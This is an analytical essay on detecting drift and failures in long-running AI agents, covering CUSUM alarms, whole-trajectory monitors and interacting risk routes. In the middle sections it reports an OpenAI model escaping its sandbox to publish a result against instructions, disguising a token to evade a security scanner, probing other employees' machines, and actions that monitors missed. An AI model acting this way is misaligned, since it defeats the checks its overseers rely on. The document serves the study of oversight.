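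None of the detectors gave a reliable early warning across models. In the main analysis, each detector averaged over 20 turns, so most of the collapse was over before the first average could be computed. The answers also gave little sign of the collapse, because a model can reason consistently from a wrong stock figure. Their logical coherence fell far less than their accuracy, and repeated answers became more alike. Şenol also calculated that a single conversation of this length can reveal only very large drops.

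These results show that a detector can't make up for a measurement that doesn't change when the work gets worse. They don't show that CUSUM fails for an agent with months of daily data. They come from three fairly small or old models, and some measurements were complete for only one of them.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible sources of a change after deployment, including the model, its tools, user feedback and refusal rules. A rise in refunds could mean the agent has drifted from its goal, a hidden defect is charging customers the wrong price, or the firm has received a bad batch of gaskets.

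### Monitoring whole trajectories

A monitor can read an agent's actions and assess where the sequence is leading, instead of counting results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company built such a monitor. Staff were using a new internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods, and it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

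In one case, the model improved a method for training small language models. It was instructed to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public benchmark called for a submission on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted the result publicly.

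OpenAI quickly closed the agent's unauthorized submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later records built on it. Within a short time, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different company, had found the submission, used its ideas in one of those records and credited it.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model because its code contained an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. Its comments explained that this was to get around the scanner, so anyone who read them could have objected. OpenAI presents the case as an example of steps that each look acceptable, but it shows a blind spot in an automatic check more than it shows harm from harmless steps.

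OpenAI suspended access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It added a monitor that reads the entire trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the incidents into tests, gave users a better view of long sessions, and trained the model to remember instructions, because its models had remembered them less well in long runs.

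Other developers and public institutes are taking similar steps. Some run a second agent alongside the first so that people don't have to rely on the first agent's account of its own work. Some cloud services let people replay an agent's every action, or erase its memory at the end of each session. Governments increasingly advise organisations to check after release whether an agent still behaves as it did when they approved it. These practices are newer and less standardised than limits on agents' permissions.

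Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends checks before an action, during it, and across several steps, because no single check catches every failure. How much checking an agent needs depends on how serious its failures could be, whether people can undo them, and how much freedom the agent has. The firm's agent would need close monitoring for payments, which are hard to reverse, and much less for drafts of product descriptions. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so the firm has reason to be selective.

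### Does trajectory monitoring work?

The public evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI added the new safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It does not report the number of cases or the rate of false alarms, and it notes that the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way during the replay.

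The label "low severity" may understate the risk of the missed cases. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it was allowed to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model explored other running machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter some belonging to other employees. The outcomes were minor, but a monitor that misses such actions could also miss similar ones that succeed.

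OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but that period is too short to reveal harm that takes months to build up. The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the attack did not directly test the monitor for internal use, but it illustrates that good monitoring in one part of a company gives little protection elsewhere.

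Independent evidence shows that models struggle to review long trajectories. The large models that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in fewer than a third of failed runs, and were less accurate on longer runs. Some flagged correct work, while others missed real failures. Scout, the small model trained for this job, was more balanced and also worked in a scientific field outside its training. Specialised monitors may therefore improve faster than general ones, at least when there is a definite mistake to find.

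The length of the record will remain a problem for monitoring agents that work for months. By the end of May, the firm's agent has taken nearly 20,000 steps. At 500 tokens per step, its record contains about 10 million tokens, more than most models can read at once. A monitor could read one session at a time, but it would miss a pattern that develops across sessions. It could work from summaries instead, but those may leave out the details that matter.

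Combining the two methods seems more promising than using either alone. A CUSUM can cover months of refunds with little computation, but it doesn't interpret any of them. When it signals a change, a model or a person can read the trajectories from the weeks when the sum was rising, which are a small part of the whole record.

### How one route hides another

So far, each check has dealt with one route, but trouble on one route can delay the discovery of another. The clearest case is weaker review, which lets hidden defects in and also leaves them there for longer. Wider access then makes each of them more expensive when it finally causes a failure. The expected daily loss is

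new defects per day × days each one survives × chance of a trigger per day × cost of a failure

Suppose 0.2 defects get through review each day, each survives for 30 days and has a 1 in 500 chance per day of causing a failure, and a failure costs €500. The expected loss is €6 a day. If the reviewer gets tired, 0.4 defects get through each day. If the people searching for old defects also become less careful, each defect survives for 60 days. If the agent then gains access to twice as many customer records, a failure costs €1,000. Each change alone would double the loss to €12 a day, but together they raise it to €48.

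An owner who examines the changes separately will underestimate the total loss. They would expect three increases of €6 to raise it from €6 to €24, half the true figure of €48.

Goal drift can also remove the signal that would have exposed a defect. Suppose the pricing script charges Swiss customers the wrong amount and they write to complain. In March, the agent would have investigated the complaints and perhaps found the fault, but in May it refunds the customers within the hour. They are satisfied, few complaints stay open, and the script continues to charge the wrong amount. The owner judges the agent by its open complaints, so both the drift and the defect become harder to see.

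An agent's access can let it delete records that people need later. If the agent has an administrator account and a scheduled job that deletes old files to save space, the job may unintentionally delete the logs from March. When the firm later looks for the first step that contributed to the harm, it won't have those logs as evidence.

When people lose skill, every alarm becomes less useful. The CUSUM may go off on 30 April as planned, but somebody still has to work out whether the refunds are justified. A colleague who hasn't dealt with customers since March may accept the agent's explanation that there was a bad batch. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people need domain knowledge to take over when automation fails, so losing skill also slows the repair.

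Some interactions instead make problems show sooner, although sometimes the failure also comes earlier. An expired login can interrupt the agent's work and lead the owner to check its other permissions. If a feedback loop brings the firm many new customers abroad, the first order in Swiss francs arrives sooner, while the person who approved the script still remembers it.

Good evidence supports some individual links, such as the decline in review during long sessions, but the studies did not measure how much several routes together delay discovery. A trial could have half of a group of firms practice regularly without their agents, then compare how long planted defects go undetected in each half.

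### Does each route have its own horizon?

The comparison table may suggest that harm shows soonest through permissions, later through skill and latest through feedback. The delay may instead depend mainly on what people measure, with the differences between routes reflecting current measurement habits.

A lot of evidence supports this alternative. For the same rise in refunds, one alarm took 161 days to go off and the other took 29. In Şenol's conversations, the collapse was obvious to anyone who knew the correct answers, but it barely showed in how coherent the replies were. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites research in which probes of a model's internal state predicted failure much earlier than its visible behaviour did. The intervals within a single route also vary widely, from three days at Hugging Face to about a year at the petrol stations.

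How soon an agent's drift is noticed also depends on how quickly its field gives feedback. Reid and colleagues observe that software is unusual because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified person. The same drift will probably be noticed sooner in software than in legal work.

But measurement can't reveal something that doesn't exist yet. It helps to split the horizon into two parts:

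detection horizon = time until there is something to measure + time until the measurement shows it

For permissions and hidden defects, the first part can be close to zero. The pricing script is faulty from the moment the agent writes it, and the supplier login is unnecessary as soon as the order arrives. Almost all of the delay comes from nobody checking, so better measurement can remove most of it.

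The first part is longer for skill. A colleague who stops placing orders on 1 April is just as good at it on 2 April, so a test that day would find no loss. Petrol margins also stayed normal for about a year, so checking them daily would have found nothing in the first months. Goal drift falls in between, because a rule can disappear in the first summary, while a habit of giving refunds takes time to form.

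So the route sets the minimum time before harm shows, and the measurement determines how much longer it takes. The view that measurement matters most is largely right for permissions and defects. For skill and for feedback between competitors, the route still causes a delay if people measure the harm itself.

They can avoid some of that delay by measuring a cause of the harm instead. The firm can count the days since the colleague last placed an order, starting on 1 April. Long before margins rise, an authority can find out which petrol stations use pricing software. It could also watch how quickly the stations match one another's price cuts, since that speed may change before margins do.

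Earlier signals are usually weaker evidence of harm. A colleague who hasn't placed an order for two months may still know which suppliers deliver late, and most unnecessary logins never cause any damage. If the owner treats every early signal as an emergency, the agent will save the firm very little work. Low-effort responses, such as withdrawing the login or asking the colleague to place next week's order by hand, make more sense at this stage.
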